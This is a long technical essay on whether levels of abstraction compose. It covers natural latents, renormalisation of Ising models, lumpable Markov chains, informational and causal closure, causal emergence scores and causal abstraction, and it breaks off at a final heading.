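The chance that the cat is on its original floor after n minutes is (1 + 0.998ⁿ)/2, which is 98 per cent after 20 minutes and 57 per cent after 1,000. The cat changes rooms so often that its original room stops helping to predict its location within minutes. The telephone theorem correctly implies that information about both the original floor and the original room disappears in the limit, but knowing the original floor still helps someone who wants to find the cat within the hour.

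The floor is a natural latent over two sightings if the time between them is neither too short nor too long. With sightings one minute apart, mediation fails by 0.78 bits, because the sightings still share information about the room even when the floor is known. Redundancy fails by 0.99 bits when they are 1,000 minutes apart, because the second sighting gives almost no information about the original floor. The sum of the two errors is smallest at five minutes, where it is 0.05 bits.

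Even then, the floor is only an approximate summary. After 20 minutes there is still a chance of about one in a million that the cat hasn't moved, so each of the sixteen rooms gives very slightly different odds for its later position. An observer who wanted the best possible predictions would have to remember all four bits. Dropping the room loses about five trillionths of a bit of information about the later position, and dropping the floor as well loses 0.86 bits. Because the two speeds are so far apart, an observer who accepts a loss of a billionth of a bit and one who accepts a tenth of a bit would both drop the room and keep the floor.

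The agreement depends on how often the cat moves between and within floors, not on the floor plan. Suppose that each minute the cat changes floors with probability 0.3 and moves within its floor with probability 0.2. After five minutes, the first sighting gives less than 0.0001 bits about the floor but about 0.009 further bits about the room. At these speeds, there is no delay at which the floor is worth remembering and the room is not. The grouping by floor is lumpable in both cases, because the chance of changing floors doesn't depend on the room. Lumpability therefore isn't enough to make the floor a useful level.

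More gaps between scales produce more levels, each summarising the one below. Suppose the owner has two such houses and moves the cat between them with a probability of one in a million each minute. After 1,000 minutes, an old sighting is nearly useless for predicting the floor but still gives 0.99 bits about the house. The room determines the floor and the floor determines the house, so summarising the room by floor and then by house gives the same result as summarising it by house directly. A flask of hot coffee has a similar structure. The velocity of a single molecule stops mattering within a billionth of a second. The temperature of the coffee matters for hours, but no longer matters after a week.

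Chan and colleagues suggest looking for levels in this way, at "plateaus" where the surviving information stays almost constant for a while. Their appendix includes a finite result, based on a conversation with Wentworth, that applies to any target and any list of variables. The variables are removed one at a time, always starting with the one whose removal loses the most information about the target. If the target has five bits of entropy and there are 100 variables, at least one removal must lose no more than 0.05 bits, since the losses can't add up to more than five. At that point every remaining variable is nearly dispensable, so any information they still carry about the target is redundant among them.

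However, a plateau of this kind may contain no information. If five of the variables contain one bit each and the other 95 contain nothing, removals stop reducing the information only when none is left. A plateau may also be trivial. If every variable has an exact duplicate, removing any one of them loses no information, and the plateau shows only that the variables come in pairs. The result guarantees a flat stretch somewhere, but a useful level also needs a substantial amount of information at that stretch and a long enough interval before that information disappears.

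### When the branch is a third of the tree

Eisenstat's recent work on condensation includes cases with no gap, such as the tree with a limb that makes up a third of its crown. The agent needs the limb's points to recover the tree's overall shape, but the agreement theorem requires a sample that avoids them. Almost perfect condensation makes this conflict unavoidable, because the same number sets both how large a sample must be to reveal a latent and how much two latents must differ.

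The agent could limit the tree latent to the trunk's position and the tree's height, and move the rest of the outline into the limb latents. Then the points outside the limb would be enough. But another agent might put slightly more of the outline into the tree latent and less into the limb latents, and nothing in the scene would favour either choice. The choice hardly arises for a twig, because its details barely affect the overall shape.

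### Two ways to divide a walk

In Eisenstat's other example, a walker starts at zero and takes 1,024 steps, each one pace to the left or right with equal probability. The observables are the positions after each step. Each position screens off the earlier positions from the later ones, because the later steps don't depend on how the walker got there.

Alice uses this to build a hierarchy. Her top latent is the position at step 512, which splits the walk in half. She then splits each half at its midpoint and continues until each interval is a single step. Bob does the same but cuts first at step 400, then cuts the second part at step 640, and then the stretch between those two cuts at step 520. Both hierarchies satisfy mediation exactly at every level, as would any other choice of cuts.

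Alice's top latent has about 5.5 bits of entropy. Bob's top latent leaves about 4.5 bits of uncertainty about it, so the two top latents don't match. If Bob also uses his latent for step 640, the uncertainty falls to 4.0 bits, and adding his latent for step 520 lowers it to 2.5 bits. With these three latents, Bob can estimate the walker's position at step 512 to within about three paces, when the walker is typically 23 paces from the start. This is the few-to-one matching that Eisenstat expects when latents aren't well-separated.

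The reason is that a random walk looks the same at every scale. The position after 100 steps gives about half a bit of information about the position after 200, and the position after 10,000 steps gives the same amount about the position after 20,000. The information falls smoothly as the time between two observations grows relative to the time before the first, so there is no plateau where everyone would draw the same line between levels. The cat's movements did have such a plateau, in the interval when the room no longer mattered but the floor still did.

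### Renormalisation

Physicists routinely build hierarchies for systems of this kind by renormalisation. They replace a fine set of variables with a coarser one, work out which law the coarser set obeys, and repeat the procedure on the result. The easiest case is the one-dimensional Ising model, a row of tiny magnets, called spins, that each point up (+1) or down (−1). The probability of an arrangement is proportional to exp(K Σ sᵢsᵢ₊₁), so neighbours tend to match. The coupling K measures the strength of this tendency and grows as the temperature falls.

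The coarser description keeps every second spin. To find its law, take a removed spin s between two kept spins, a and b, and add up the probabilities for s = 1 and s = −1. The sum is proportional to

e^(K(a+b)) + e^(−K(a+b)),

which is 2 cosh 2K if a and b match and 2 if they don't. A direct coupling K′ between a and b has the same effect if e^(2K′) = cosh 2K, and this rearranges to

tanh K′ = tanh² K.

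The kept spins therefore form another Ising row with a weaker coupling. If the coupling K starts at 1, it falls to 0.66 after one step and 0.35 after two.

In the formula, tanh K is the correlation between neighbouring spins. Neighbours in the coarser row were two places apart in the original, where the correlation is tanh² K. Two steps give tanh⁴ K, the same as keeping every fourth spin from the start, so summarising in two steps gives exactly the same spins and the same law as summarising in one. Each level also has a complete law of its own, so an agent can make calculations about the coarse row without going back to the fine one. However, the correlation between neighbours shrinks with each step. After four steps, when only every sixteenth spin remains, it is about 0.013 and there is almost nothing left to summarise.

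These levels aren't made of natural latents. Mediation holds because the removed spins are independent of one another given the kept spins, but redundancy fails because no single removed spin reveals the kept ones. Two agents can therefore agree about the law but not the variables. If Alice keeps the even-numbered spins and Bob keeps the odd-numbered ones, both get a coupling of 0.66 from an original coupling of 1. But even if Alice knows all of her spins, she has about 0.31 bits of uncertainty about each of Bob's.

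Exact composition also depends on how the agent summarises. Suppose the spins lie on a square grid, and the agent replaces each three-by-three block with a single spin that follows the majority. Doing this twice can give a different result from taking one vote over a nine-by-nine block. If five of the nine small blocks have five up spins each and the others have none, the two-step vote gives an up spin, although only 25 of the 81 spins point up. Averaging over blocks of equal size avoids this problem, but the coarse variables can then take more than two values, so they are no longer the same kind of object as the original spins.

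### A coarse level without a law

On a grid, each spin has four neighbours, a, b, c and d, and removing the spin gives 2 cosh(K(a + b + c + d)). This expression has three possible values, depending on whether the four neighbours all match, split three to one or split evenly. Couplings between pairs of neighbours can't reproduce all three, so the coarse law also needs a term that involves the four spins jointly. The pair couplings include some between spins on opposite sides of the gap, which didn't interact directly before. Further steps continue to add couplings over longer distances and among more spins. In practice, physicists keep the few couplings that seem to matter and drop the rest.

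The probabilities still compose, since keeping every second row and column of spins, and then every second of those, leaves the same spins and the same distribution as keeping every fourth from the start. But renormalisation assumes that the coarse distribution also has a law, meaning a set of couplings that generates it. Van Enter, Fernández and Sokal (1992) proved in *Regularity Properties and Pathologies of Position-Space Renormalization-Group Transformations* that some coarse distributions have no such couplings.

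They allow a very wide class of laws, in which couplings may link spins at any distance and in groups of any size, provided that the total strength of the couplings affecting any given spin is finite. Every such law has the testable consequence that, if all the spins around a given spin are fixed out to a great distance, the spins beyond that distance make almost no difference to it.

The proof keeps only the spins whose row and column numbers are both even, and fixes them in a chessboard pattern of up and down, except for the one at the centre. Nearly every removed spin that touches kept spins touches one that points up and one that points down. Their effects cancel, so the removed spins behave almost like a separate Ising model. Some of the removed spins have only two neighbours left, and summing out these spins leaves an ordinary square grid with a coupling of ½ log cosh 2K, the same formula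 as for the one-dimensional row.

A square grid has a critical coupling of about 0.441. Above it, the grid has two stable phases, one mostly up and one mostly down, and conditions at a distant edge can determine which phase fills the interior. The effective coupling between the removed spins exceeds 0.441 only if K is above 0.764, about 1.73 times the critical coupling. Suppose K is that large and the chessboard fills a large square. If the kept spins just outside the square all point up, they push the removed spins inside into the up phase, all the way to the centre, which makes the kept spin at the centre more likely to point up. If the outer spins all point down, the effect is reversed. This difference doesn't vanish as the square grows, so no law in the class can describe the kept spins.

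In natural-latent terms, the nearby coarse variables fail to screen off the centre from the distant ones. The influence passes through the finer spins that the coarse description leaves out. An agent that discarded those spins would see distant parts of its coarse model affect each other with no visible connection.

A large chessboard pattern almost never occurs, especially when the coupling is strong and most spins point the same way, so an agent that already tolerates small errors might ignore such patterns. Van Enter's 1998 review, *The Renormalization-Group peculiarities of Griffiths and Pearce*, describes several attempts to do this by requiring a law only for typical arrangements. They succeed for some of the examples, but van Enter considered it unclear whether they could rebuild the whole sequence of coarser and coarser laws. Van Enter and colleagues also proved that the same failure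 occurs at low temperatures for some schemes that use block averages or majority votes instead of discarding spins.

The other main result is more favourable to a hierarchy. A coarse distribution has at most one law in the class, apart from different ways of writing the same couplings. An agent may therefore find no law at a given level, but it can't find two that conflict.

Missing laws can also reappear at coarser levels. According to van Enter's review, when the original grid is well away from a phase transition, thinning out the spins a few times can produce a distribution with no law, and thinning them out many more times can produce one that has a law again. A stack of descriptions can therefore lack a law only in the middle. An agent that goes straight from the fine grid to the very coarse one finds a usable law at both ends, but an agent that climbs one level at a time, carrying only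 the law from each level to the next, can't get past the first level that lacks one.

### The critical grid

At the critical coupling, the patterns in a grid have no characteristic size, as in the random walk. Large patches of up spins contain smaller patches of down spins, which contain smaller patches in turn. Doubling the distance between two faraway spins reduces their correlation by about 16 per cent, whatever the original distance.

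Renormalisation is most useful in this case, because a coarse grid can have the same law as the finer one it came from. Thinning out the spins can't preserve the law. If it did, neighbouring spins would have to be as correlated as spins two places apart, and by repetition four and eight places apart, so the correlation would never fall with distance. Physicists therefore usually work with blocks of spins.

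Even the first step is hard to justify at the critical point. Van Enter credits Haller and Kennedy with the first proofs that a law exists there after a single step, for one scheme that thins out spins and another that uses a softened majority vote. Some other schemes turn a critical distribution into one with no law. Whether the next level up has a law therefore depends partly on how the agent builds it.

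Suppose Alice and Bob both choose schemes that work, but Alice uses blocks two spins wide and Bob uses blocks three spins wide. Alice's levels have blocks 2, 4, 8 and 16 spins wide, and Bob's have blocks 3, 9 and 27 spins wide. No power of two greater than 1 is also a power of three, so none of her levels has the same block width as any of his. They can still agree on facts about the grid as a whole, such as the 16 per cent fall in correlation, but how closely their variables correspond is undecided.

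Each of Bob's nine-spin-wide blocks overlaps exactly four of Alice's eight-spin-wide blocks. Her four block spins should therefore give a fair estimate of his, much as three of Bob's latents located the walker for Alice. Eisenstat asks what the agreement theorem implies about two renormalisation schemes, and whether the few-to-one matching in the random walk extends to the critical Ising model, but leaves both questions open. If that matching is the best available, two agents could translate between concepts of roughly the same size without sharing any levels, and the number of levels between one spin and the whole grid would depend on the agent.

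## When a coarse description predicts its own future

Renormalisation is used to find laws that describe which arrangements of spins are likely at one moment. An agent also needs to predict what will happen next, preferably from the coarse description alone. This was easy in the example of the cat in the two-storey house, because the floor the cat is on now fixes its chance of being on each floor a minute later, whatever room it is in. Mathematicians have studied this property most thoroughly in Markov chains, systems in which the chance of each next state depends only on the present state.

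### Groupings of groupings

John Kemeny and Laurie Snell, in their textbook *Finite Markov Chains*, call a grouping of states lumpable if the present group alone fixes the chance of moving to each group. Let P(B | x) be the chance that a system in state x will next be in group B. Then for every pair of groups A and B,

P(B | x) = P(B | x′) for all x and x′ in A.

They proved that the groups form a Markov chain from every possible starting point exactly when this condition holds (*Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics* (2026) gives a recent account). *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* (2016) repeats their example of the weather in the Land of Oz. A nice day there is always followed by rain or snow, with equal probability. After rain or snow, the same weather returns half the time, and each of the other two follows a quarter of the time. Grouping rain and snow as "bad weather" is lumpable,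 because a nice day is equally likely to follow either one. Rain and nice days can't be lumped together, because snow follows a nice day half the time but a rainy day only a quarter of the time.

Lumpable groupings stack. Suppose the groups A₁, …, Aₘ are lumpable, and someone sorts them into larger groups B₁, …, Bₖ that are lumpable for the chain of A's. For a state x in Aᵢ,

P(Bⱼ | x) = Σ P(A | x) = Σ P(A | Aᵢ) = P(Bⱼ | Aᵢ),

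where the sums run over the A's inside Bⱼ. The second step uses the first grouping's lumpability. By the second grouping's lumpability, the result is the same for every Aᵢ in the same larger group. So the B's are a lumpable grouping of the original states, and summarising in two steps gives the same states and the same law as summarising in one.

Exact lumpability is rare. According to *Information-Theoretic Reduction of Markov Chains* (2022), the lumpable chains for any given grouping are a null set, so transition probabilities picked at random would almost never qualify. But symmetry can produce lumpability. *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* proves that if swapping certain states leaves all the probabilities unchanged, the chain is lumpable when those states are grouped together. This helps with systems made of many identical parts, such as molecules.

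Approximate versions also combine fairly well across levels. If the probabilities at each of six levels differ from those at the level below by at most one percentage point, the top level's prediction for the next step is off by at most six percentage points. Errors can still build up over many time steps.

### Two valid levels that do not combine

A system can have several lumpable groupings that don't fit into a single hierarchy of levels. Suppose its state is three bits, a, b and c, and c never changes. At each step, a and b are each a fair coin flip, but they are equal if c is 0 and opposite if c is 1.

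| Grouping | Next step from (0, 0, 0) | Next step from (0, 0, 1) | Lumpable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| By a | 0 or 1, equally likely | 0 or 1, equally likely | yes |
| By b | 0 or 1, equally likely | 0 or 1, equally likely | yes |
| By a and b together | (0, 0) or (1, 1) | (0, 1) or (1, 0) | no |

An agent that tracks only *a* can ignore the rest without losing any predictive accuracy, and the same is true of *b*. But an agent that tracks both *a* and *b* also needs *c*.

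With c fixed, this problem lasts only one step, because whether a and b match then reveals c. If a coin flip also resets c at every step, the problem is permanent. The problem can also arise when a and b aren't pure noise. Suppose two lamps each have a one in ten chance of switching on or off each minute, and a hidden coin flip decides whether, in that minute, they can switch only together or only separately. Each lamp's next state depends on its own current state according to a fixed law, but the hidden coin gives about 0.15 bits of information about the next state of the pair.

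Merging the groups of two lumpable groupings wherever they overlap, until no overlaps remain, always produces a coarser lumpable grouping. Each merged group is a union of whole groups from each original grouping, so two states that share a group in either original have the same chance of moving into any given merged group. A chain of such pairs connects all the states in a merged group, so these chances are the same for all of them.

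Merging any two lumpable groupings that include both a and b gives a coarser lumpable grouping that still includes both, so there is a unique coarsest one. In the examples above, it is the full state. An agent that wants to combine two good levels may therefore have to model the system in full detail.

### Three kinds of closure

*Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) extends these ideas to processes with memory. It compares a self-contained level to software, which does the same thing regardless of what individual electrons in the computer are doing. Let X be the detailed process and Z the coarse one.

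Z is informationally closed if the past of X gives no information about the future of Z beyond what the past of Z already gives:

I(past of X; future of Z | past of Z) = 0.

Causal closure compares two ways of sorting histories. One sorts the histories of Z, putting two together if they lead to the same forecast for Z. This produces the ε-machine, the smallest set of states that predicts Z from its own past. The other sorts the histories of X, again by their forecasts for Z. Z is causally closed if the two sortings match, so that every difference that matters to its future is visible at its own level. (This guarantees control over Z only if X leaves out nothing relevant.)

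Computational closure requires the ε-machine of Z to be a coarser version of the ε-machine of X. An agent can then find the coarse theory by simplifying the detailed one.

Rosas and colleagues prove that informational and causal closure are equivalent. Both imply computational closure if Z depends only on the present state of X, but the converse is false. One of their counterexamples amounts to a screen that shows fair coin tosses while the hidden state already contains the next toss. Someone watching the screen can only guess what comes next, so the screen's ε-machine has a single state, and a one-state machine is a coarse version of any other ε-machine. The level is therefore computationally closed, but it isn't informationally closed, because the hidden state reveals the next toss.

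In this example, even computational closure depends on how the system starts. If the hidden toss always matches the visible one at the beginning, the first two tosses on the screen are the same, so they no longer look independent. Informational closure depends mainly on the transition probabilities, so it is more robust.

Predicting a level's future from the level alone can also require memory. Suppose a system cycles through states 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the coarse description shows A for the first two states and B for the others, giving A, A, B, B, A, A and so on. An A can be followed by either letter, so the grouping isn't lumpable. But the last two letters determine the next one, so the level is informationally closed for an agent that remembers them. Rosas and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, informationally closed levels correspond to lumpable groupings of the ε-machine's states.

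They also state that the closed levels form a sublattice of all coarse descriptions, so combining two closed levels would always give another closed level. The bits a and b are a counterexample when a coin flip resets c at every step. Their proof shows only that coarse descriptions are partially ordered, with full detail at one end and a constant at the other.

Rosas and colleagues prefer to order the ε-machines instead of the levels themselves, which removes some spurious levels. A stream of pure noise is informationally closed, but its ε-machine has only one state, like the ε-machine of a constant. If a system contains two copies of the same process, they have the same ε-machine, so they count as one computation.

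### Closed levels in familiar models

The worked examples come from several fields:

| System | Detailed state | Closed coarse variable |
|---|---|---|
| Gas in two connected chambers | Chamber of each molecule | Number of molecules in the left chamber |
| Magnet in which every spin affects every other equally | Direction of each spin | Total energy |
| Walker on a network with clusters | Current node | Current cluster |
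| Refugees moving between places | Each person's location | Number of people in each place |
| Hopfield network, a simple model of memory | Activity of each neuron | Similarity to each stored memory |

The gas follows the Ehrenfest model. At each step, one of n molecules is chosen at random and moves to the other chamber with probability q. If z molecules are on the left, the number there falls by one with probability qz/n and rises by one with probability q(n − z)/n. These probabilities don't depend on which molecules are on the left. Forty molecules have about a trillion possible arrangements, but the number on the left has only 41 possible values.

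The walker gives a ladder with three levels: node, cluster and cluster size. Suppose two clusters have 10 nodes each and three have 20. The walker usually moves within its cluster and occasionally jumps to another, and the chance of each jump depends only on the sizes of the clusters. The current cluster predicts the next cluster, and its size predicts the next cluster's size. The top level is valid because clusters of equal size behave alike, even though they needn't be close together.

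In the Hopfield network, each neuron's chance of firing depends on the others only through the network's overall similarity to each stored memory. A network of a thousand neurons that stores five memories therefore has a closed description with five numbers.

The magnet example depends heavily on symmetry. In a long row of spins where only neighbours interact, a single down spin among up spins has the same energy as a block of three down spins, since each has two boundaries where neighbours disagree. Flipping the single down spin lowers the energy, but no single flip can lower the energy of the block, so the row's energy doesn't predict its own future. Closure can fail in the other systems too if their parts stop being interchangeable. Applying the theory to data is also hard, because the ε-machine of a large system can be enormous.

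### Levels that add something

*Emergence* (2025), a review that ranges from physics to sociology, questions how these closures relate to emergence if emergence means novelty. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel has a similar complaint, since a single group containing every state is lumpable but useless. In *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025), he argues that closure shows which coarse descriptions are valid, and that a further measure is needed to show which ones add to an explanation of how the system works.

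Hoel's score rewards a level for two things: each state should have few possible successors (determinism), and different states should have different successors (specificity). For a level with n states, the two parts combine into

score = I(present state; next state) / log₂ n,

with every present state treated as equally likely. The score is 1 if each state leads to its own unique successor and 0 if the present state reveals nothing about the next.

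Suppose eight states form two groups of four, and the system moves at random among the states in its current group. The present state gives one bit of information about the next, out of a possible three, so the score is 0.33. If we merge each group into one state, the present state still gives one bit, but one bit is now the maximum, so the score is 1. Hoel counts the gain of 0.67 as causation that the detailed description lacks.

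*Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) surveys an earlier version of the theory, which used effective information, the same quantity without the division by log₂ n. Effective information does not increase in this example, which Hoel regards as a defect of the old measure. The new score improves because the coarse level makes the same one-bit prediction with fewer states, which lowers the denominator from three to one. A sceptic could call this efficient compression, which Hoel wants the theory to go beyond.

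Critics of the earlier version objected to treating all states as equally likely, since real systems visit some states far more often than others. Hoel replies that causation concerns what would happen under each possible intervention, so observed frequencies are the wrong weights. *Engineering Emergence* (Jansma and Hoel, 2025) compares this to testing a light switch by trying it up and down, without counting the atoms in each position. Hoel adds that coarse levels can still gain when the weights are the observed frequencies. That is true of the two groups of four, where the frequencies happen to be equal at both levels, but it doesn't answer the objection about the denominator.

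In a 2025 theory, Hoel follows one path from fine to coarse and records the gain at each step, discarding any level whose predictions differ from those of the detailed chain over five steps of the chain. In one eight-state system, most of the gain comes at the last step on the path, when two groups of four states are each merged into a single state. In a similar system, one state in each group behaves differently from the other three, and more of the gain comes earlier. Hoel uses the entropy of the gains to measure how evenly they are spread along the path. It is 1.67 bits in the first system and 2.07 in the second.

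The result depends on the path, so Jansma and Hoel consider every possible grouping. Eight states can be grouped in 4,140 ways. A grouping belongs to the hierarchy if it scores higher than every finer grouping below it. In a five-state system with one starting state, two states that form a cycle and two end states, only five of the 52 groupings qualify. The largest gain comes from the intuitive division into start, cycle and end. Jansma and Hoel also build seven-state systems in which just one of 877 groupings adds anything.

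The gains generally don't sum to the system's total score, so they aren't shares of a fixed amount. Jansma and Hoel also no longer require the levels to be consistent with the detailed dynamics, which is a more serious problem for a hierarchy. They report that checking for consistency made no significant difference, but they don't show the data.

In small systems, a grouping can raise the score without being lumpable. Suppose a disease has an early and a late stage, and recovery is permanent. Someone in the early stage will still be ill the next day, with an equal chance of being in either stage. Someone in the late stage recovers by the next day half the time and is otherwise equally likely to be in either stage. With three states the score is 0.42, and grouping the two stages as "ill" raises it to 0.55, so "ill" counts as a level that adds something. But the grouping isn't lumpable. The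 coarse model gives every ill patient a one in four chance of recovering by the next day, when the true chance is zero in the early stage and one in two in the late stage.

### The smallest adequate world model

So far we have assumed that the detailed process is known, but an agent sees only the results of its actions and has to hypothesize what produces them. In *AI in a vat*, Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025) study how much a simulated world for testing AI agents can be simplified before an agent could tell the difference. They call the relation between actions and outcomes an interface, and a set of hidden states that reproduces it a world model.

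The natural way to shrink a world model is to merge states that, for every action, give the same probabilities of outcomes and of transitions between merged groups. This is lumpability with actions and outcomes added. The result, once no more states can merge, depends on where the merging started.

For example, Alice thinks the machine showing coin tosses on the screen decides each toss one step ahead, so her world model has two hidden states, "heads next" and "tails next". These can't be merged because they lead to different outcomes. Bob thinks each toss happens when it appears, so his model needs only one state. Both models generate fair coin tosses and neither can be made smaller by merging states, but they have different numbers of states.

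We can reduce the models further if we allow negative numbers in place of probabilities. The resulting models still give the correct probabilities for outcomes, but nobody can simulate their hidden states, because a state can't have a negative chance of occurring.

The ambiguity disappears for predictive models, whose states contain no information about future outcomes beyond what past actions and outcomes reveal. Rosas and colleagues prove that every predictive model of a given interface can be reduced to the same smallest model, the ε-transducer, by merging states. Its states are groups of histories that lead to the same forecasts for every sequence of future actions. Alice's model isn't predictive, since its hidden state reveals the next toss. But if she tracks only her beliefs about that state, which are always fifty-fifty, she needs just one state, as Bob does.

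Two agents with the same interface can imagine completely different worlds, but their best predictions need the same distinctions. Both agents also have the same closed levels available above that base, though they may choose different ones. The theorem requires exact predictions and identical interfaces, so it doesn't cover agents with different senses.

The smallest model may also be too big to store. For a coin of unknown bias, each count of heads and tails gives a different forecast, so the number of states grows without limit as the tosses continue. An agent with limited memory has to merge states that differ slightly, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that two agents will merge the same ones.

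### Predicting the future and summarising the present

A natural latent summarises what several observables have in common, but it may not predict anything about the next moment. Suppose two guards both know today's password, which is either "yes" or "no". Each guard also tosses a private coin every day, and the first guard's toss decides tomorrow's password. Today's password is an exact natural latent over what the two guards know, because either guard can supply it and their private tosses are independent. But it gives no information about tomorrow's password, which the first guard already knows.

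Another system in *Software in the natural world* shows the reverse case. It is a ring of cells, each on or off. Under rule 150, a cell will be on at the next step if an odd number of cells among itself and its two neighbours are on now. Each cell affects three cells, so whether the total number of "on" cells is odd never changes, and this one bit predicts its own future perfectly. But if the ring starts at random, the cells are independent and their only natural latent is empty. Even someone who sees every cell except one can't tell whether the total is odd, so the bit isn't a weak natural latent either.

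The Ehrenfest gas is a more ordinary case. At equilibrium, each molecule is equally likely to be in either chamber, independently of the others. The number of molecules in the left chamber is a total over independent parts, so looking for what the molecules have in common won't find it.

An agent could instead use snapshots at different times as the observables. It would then find conserved quantities such as energy, as in the telephone theorem, but miss the number of molecules on the left, which changes at random.

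Waiting longer between snapshots doesn't help, because the gas has no gap between timescales. Each step multiplies both the correlation between a molecule's present and later positions and the correlation between present and later counts by 1 − 2q/n. With forty molecules and a long delay, two snapshots share roughly forty times as much information as the two counts do. Conditioning on the count leaves nearly all of that shared information, so the count doesn't mediate between the snapshots. An agent still needs only the count to predict later counts.

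## Whether causal models at different levels compose

The number of molecules in a chamber predicts later numbers as long as nobody interferes with the gas. To act, an agent also has to know what would happen if someone interfered, which requires a causal model. A causal model gives each variable an equation that computes it from its causes and from background factors the model doesn't explain. Intervening on a variable means replacing its equation with a chosen value and leaving every other equation unchanged.

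In *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017) describe a room with two light bulbs and a window. Each bulb is on half the time, daylight comes in half the time, and any one of the three is enough to light the room. The room is therefore light with probability 7/8. Unscrewing one bulb lowers this to 3/4, and unscrewing both lowers it to 1/2.

### Intervening first or summarising first

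Let τ be a map that turns detailed states into coarse ones, and ω a map that turns detailed interventions into coarse ones. Rubenstein and colleagues call the coarse model an exact transformation of the detailed one if, for every allowed intervention i,

τ(P_fine under i) = P_coarse under ω(i).

Intervening in the detailed model and then summarising the result must give the same probabilities as translating the intervention and carrying it out in the coarse model. If one intervention does everything another does and more, the map ω must also preserve that relation between their coarse versions.

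Total cholesterol fails this test. Doctors once treated it as a cause of heart disease, but trials of diets that raised it gave conflicting results. In the account Rubenstein and colleagues use, one kind of cholesterol (LDL) raises the risk of heart disease and another (HDL) lowers it. A diet that adds 20 units of LDL and one that adds 20 units of HDL raise the total equally but have opposite effects on the risk, so no coarse model that includes only the total can predict both effects correctly.

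Exact transformations compose. Suppose τ₁ and ω₁ link a fine model to a middle one, and τ₂ and ω₂ link the middle model to a coarse one. Then

τ₂(τ₁(P_fine under i)) = τ₂(P_middle under ω₁(i)) = P_coarse under ω₂(ω₁(i)).

This result assumes that both links use the same list of allowed interventions on the middle model. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, describe an election with 99 voters in three groups of 33, where a campaign can run either, both or neither of two adverts. The coarse model keeps only each group's total vote and the winner. It is an exact transformation if running adverts is the only intervention, but forcing one person to vote yes doesn't correspond to any particular group total. If someone builds a third model on top of the coarse one and checks it for interventions that set the group totals, the two links don't compose, because the first covers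 only adverts.

### Stricter definitions

Beckers and Halpern argue that exact transformations ignore differences that matter. Suppose patients with a certain gene recover only if treated, and patients without it recover only if untreated. If half of all patients have the gene, half recover with the treatment and half recover without it. A model in which the treatment does nothing and recovery is a coin toss gives these same probabilities under every intervention, so it counts as an exact transformation. Yet the treatment determines whether each patient recovers, and if 90 per cent of patients had the gene, the coin-toss model would fail badly.

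Beckers and Halpern therefore require the models to match for any distribution of the background factors. They also object that a freely chosen ω can hide differences between interventions, so they derive ω from τ. They expect constructive abstraction to be the most useful definition. It also requires each coarse variable to summarise its own separate cluster of detailed variables. They conjectured that strong abstraction, a slightly weaker notion, always has this form under minor technical conditions, but *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) gives examples that don't. *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (2024) avoids the first problem by using a different framework, where consistency doesn't depend on the probabilities.

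Constructive abstractions can also be chained, since clusters of clusters are still clusters and the argument above carries over. But going through a middle level can lose interventions. Suppose the top level records only whether a majority of the 99 votes are in favour. Forcing 50 yes votes, 17 in each of two groups and 16 in the third, guarantees a majority. A direct map from votes to majority treats this as setting the majority to "yes", but the intervention has no counterpart in a map that goes through the group totals, because it doesn't fix any of them. The two maps agree on every intervention they both cover, but the direct map covers more.

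### Errors along a chain

Rischel and Weichwald (2021), in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, argue that approximate abstractions should compose too, and construct a framework where the error of a chain is at most the sum of the errors of its links. If we measure error as the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to any event, the reasoning for a two-link chain is simple. For a given intervention, the middle model's prediction differs from the fine model's, summarised at the middle level, by at most the first link's error, e₁. Summarising both at the coarse level can't increase that difference. The coarse model's prediction differs from the summarised middle prediction by at most the second link's error, e₂, so the total error is at most e₁ + e₂. With five links, each with an error of 0.02, the top model's probabilities are off by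 at most ten percentage points. Redundancy in stacked latents and approximately lumpable groupings have the same kind of additive bound.

This argument uses the worst error over all interventions. An average error is easier to estimate, and in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) prove the same bound for averages, but only if the interventions at different levels occur with compatible frequencies. Suppose a coarse state contains two middle states, one containing a single fine state and the other containing nine. The middle model is right about the single state and completely wrong about the nine, and the top link is perfect. Testing the first link by picking a middle state at random gives an average error of 0.5. Testing the whole chain by picking one of the ten fine states at random gives 0.9, which is more than the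 sum of the links' errors. As with the earlier average of averages, the mismatch arises because the first test gives equal weight to groups of different sizes.

An agent can also keep a link exact by treating the discrepancy as a mistake about the lower level. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) proves that if a coarse model is an approximate constructive abstraction of a detailed one, and the two meet a consistency condition, then the coarse model is an exact abstraction of some other detailed model of the same kind.

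### Abstraction in category theory

Several definitions of causal abstraction are now in use, with no consensus about which to use when. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, unify many of them with category theory, the mathematics of how processes combine. They start from queries, which are questions that a model can answer, such as how setting one variable affects the others. If Q_L is a query to the low-level model and Q_H the matching query to the high-level one, the models must satisfy

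Q_H ∘ τ = τ ∘ Q_L,

where ∘ means that the operation on the right comes first. Category theorists call a family of maps with this property a natural transformation. Such families compose: if τ₁ links L to a middle model M and τ₂ links M to H, then τ₂ ∘ τ₁ ∘ Q_L = τ₂ ∘ Q_M ∘ τ₁ = Q_H ∘ τ₂ ∘ τ₁. Exact transformations and constructive abstractions are both special cases.

Lorenz and Tull also distinguish two ways of matching queries. A downward abstraction sends each high-level query to a low-level one, so "set the temperature" becomes "set the motions of all the molecules", with the values left open. An upward abstraction starts from concrete low-level actions and sends each to at most one high-level action. For example, it can send all the molecular arrangements that give a temperature of 20 degrees to the same temperature setting. The literature usually presents abstractions as upward, but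 Lorenz and Tull consider the downward kind more fundamental.

Two models can give matching answers even though their parts don't correspond. Lorenz and Tull therefore define a stronger, mechanism-level abstraction, in which each high-level mechanism matches a particular arrangement of low-level mechanisms. This would suit an agent that wants to repair or replace one part of a model without checking the rest. Lorenz and Tull prove which ways of clustering the variables allow mechanism-level abstraction, but leave open how often real examples qualify.

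### Two models of one forest

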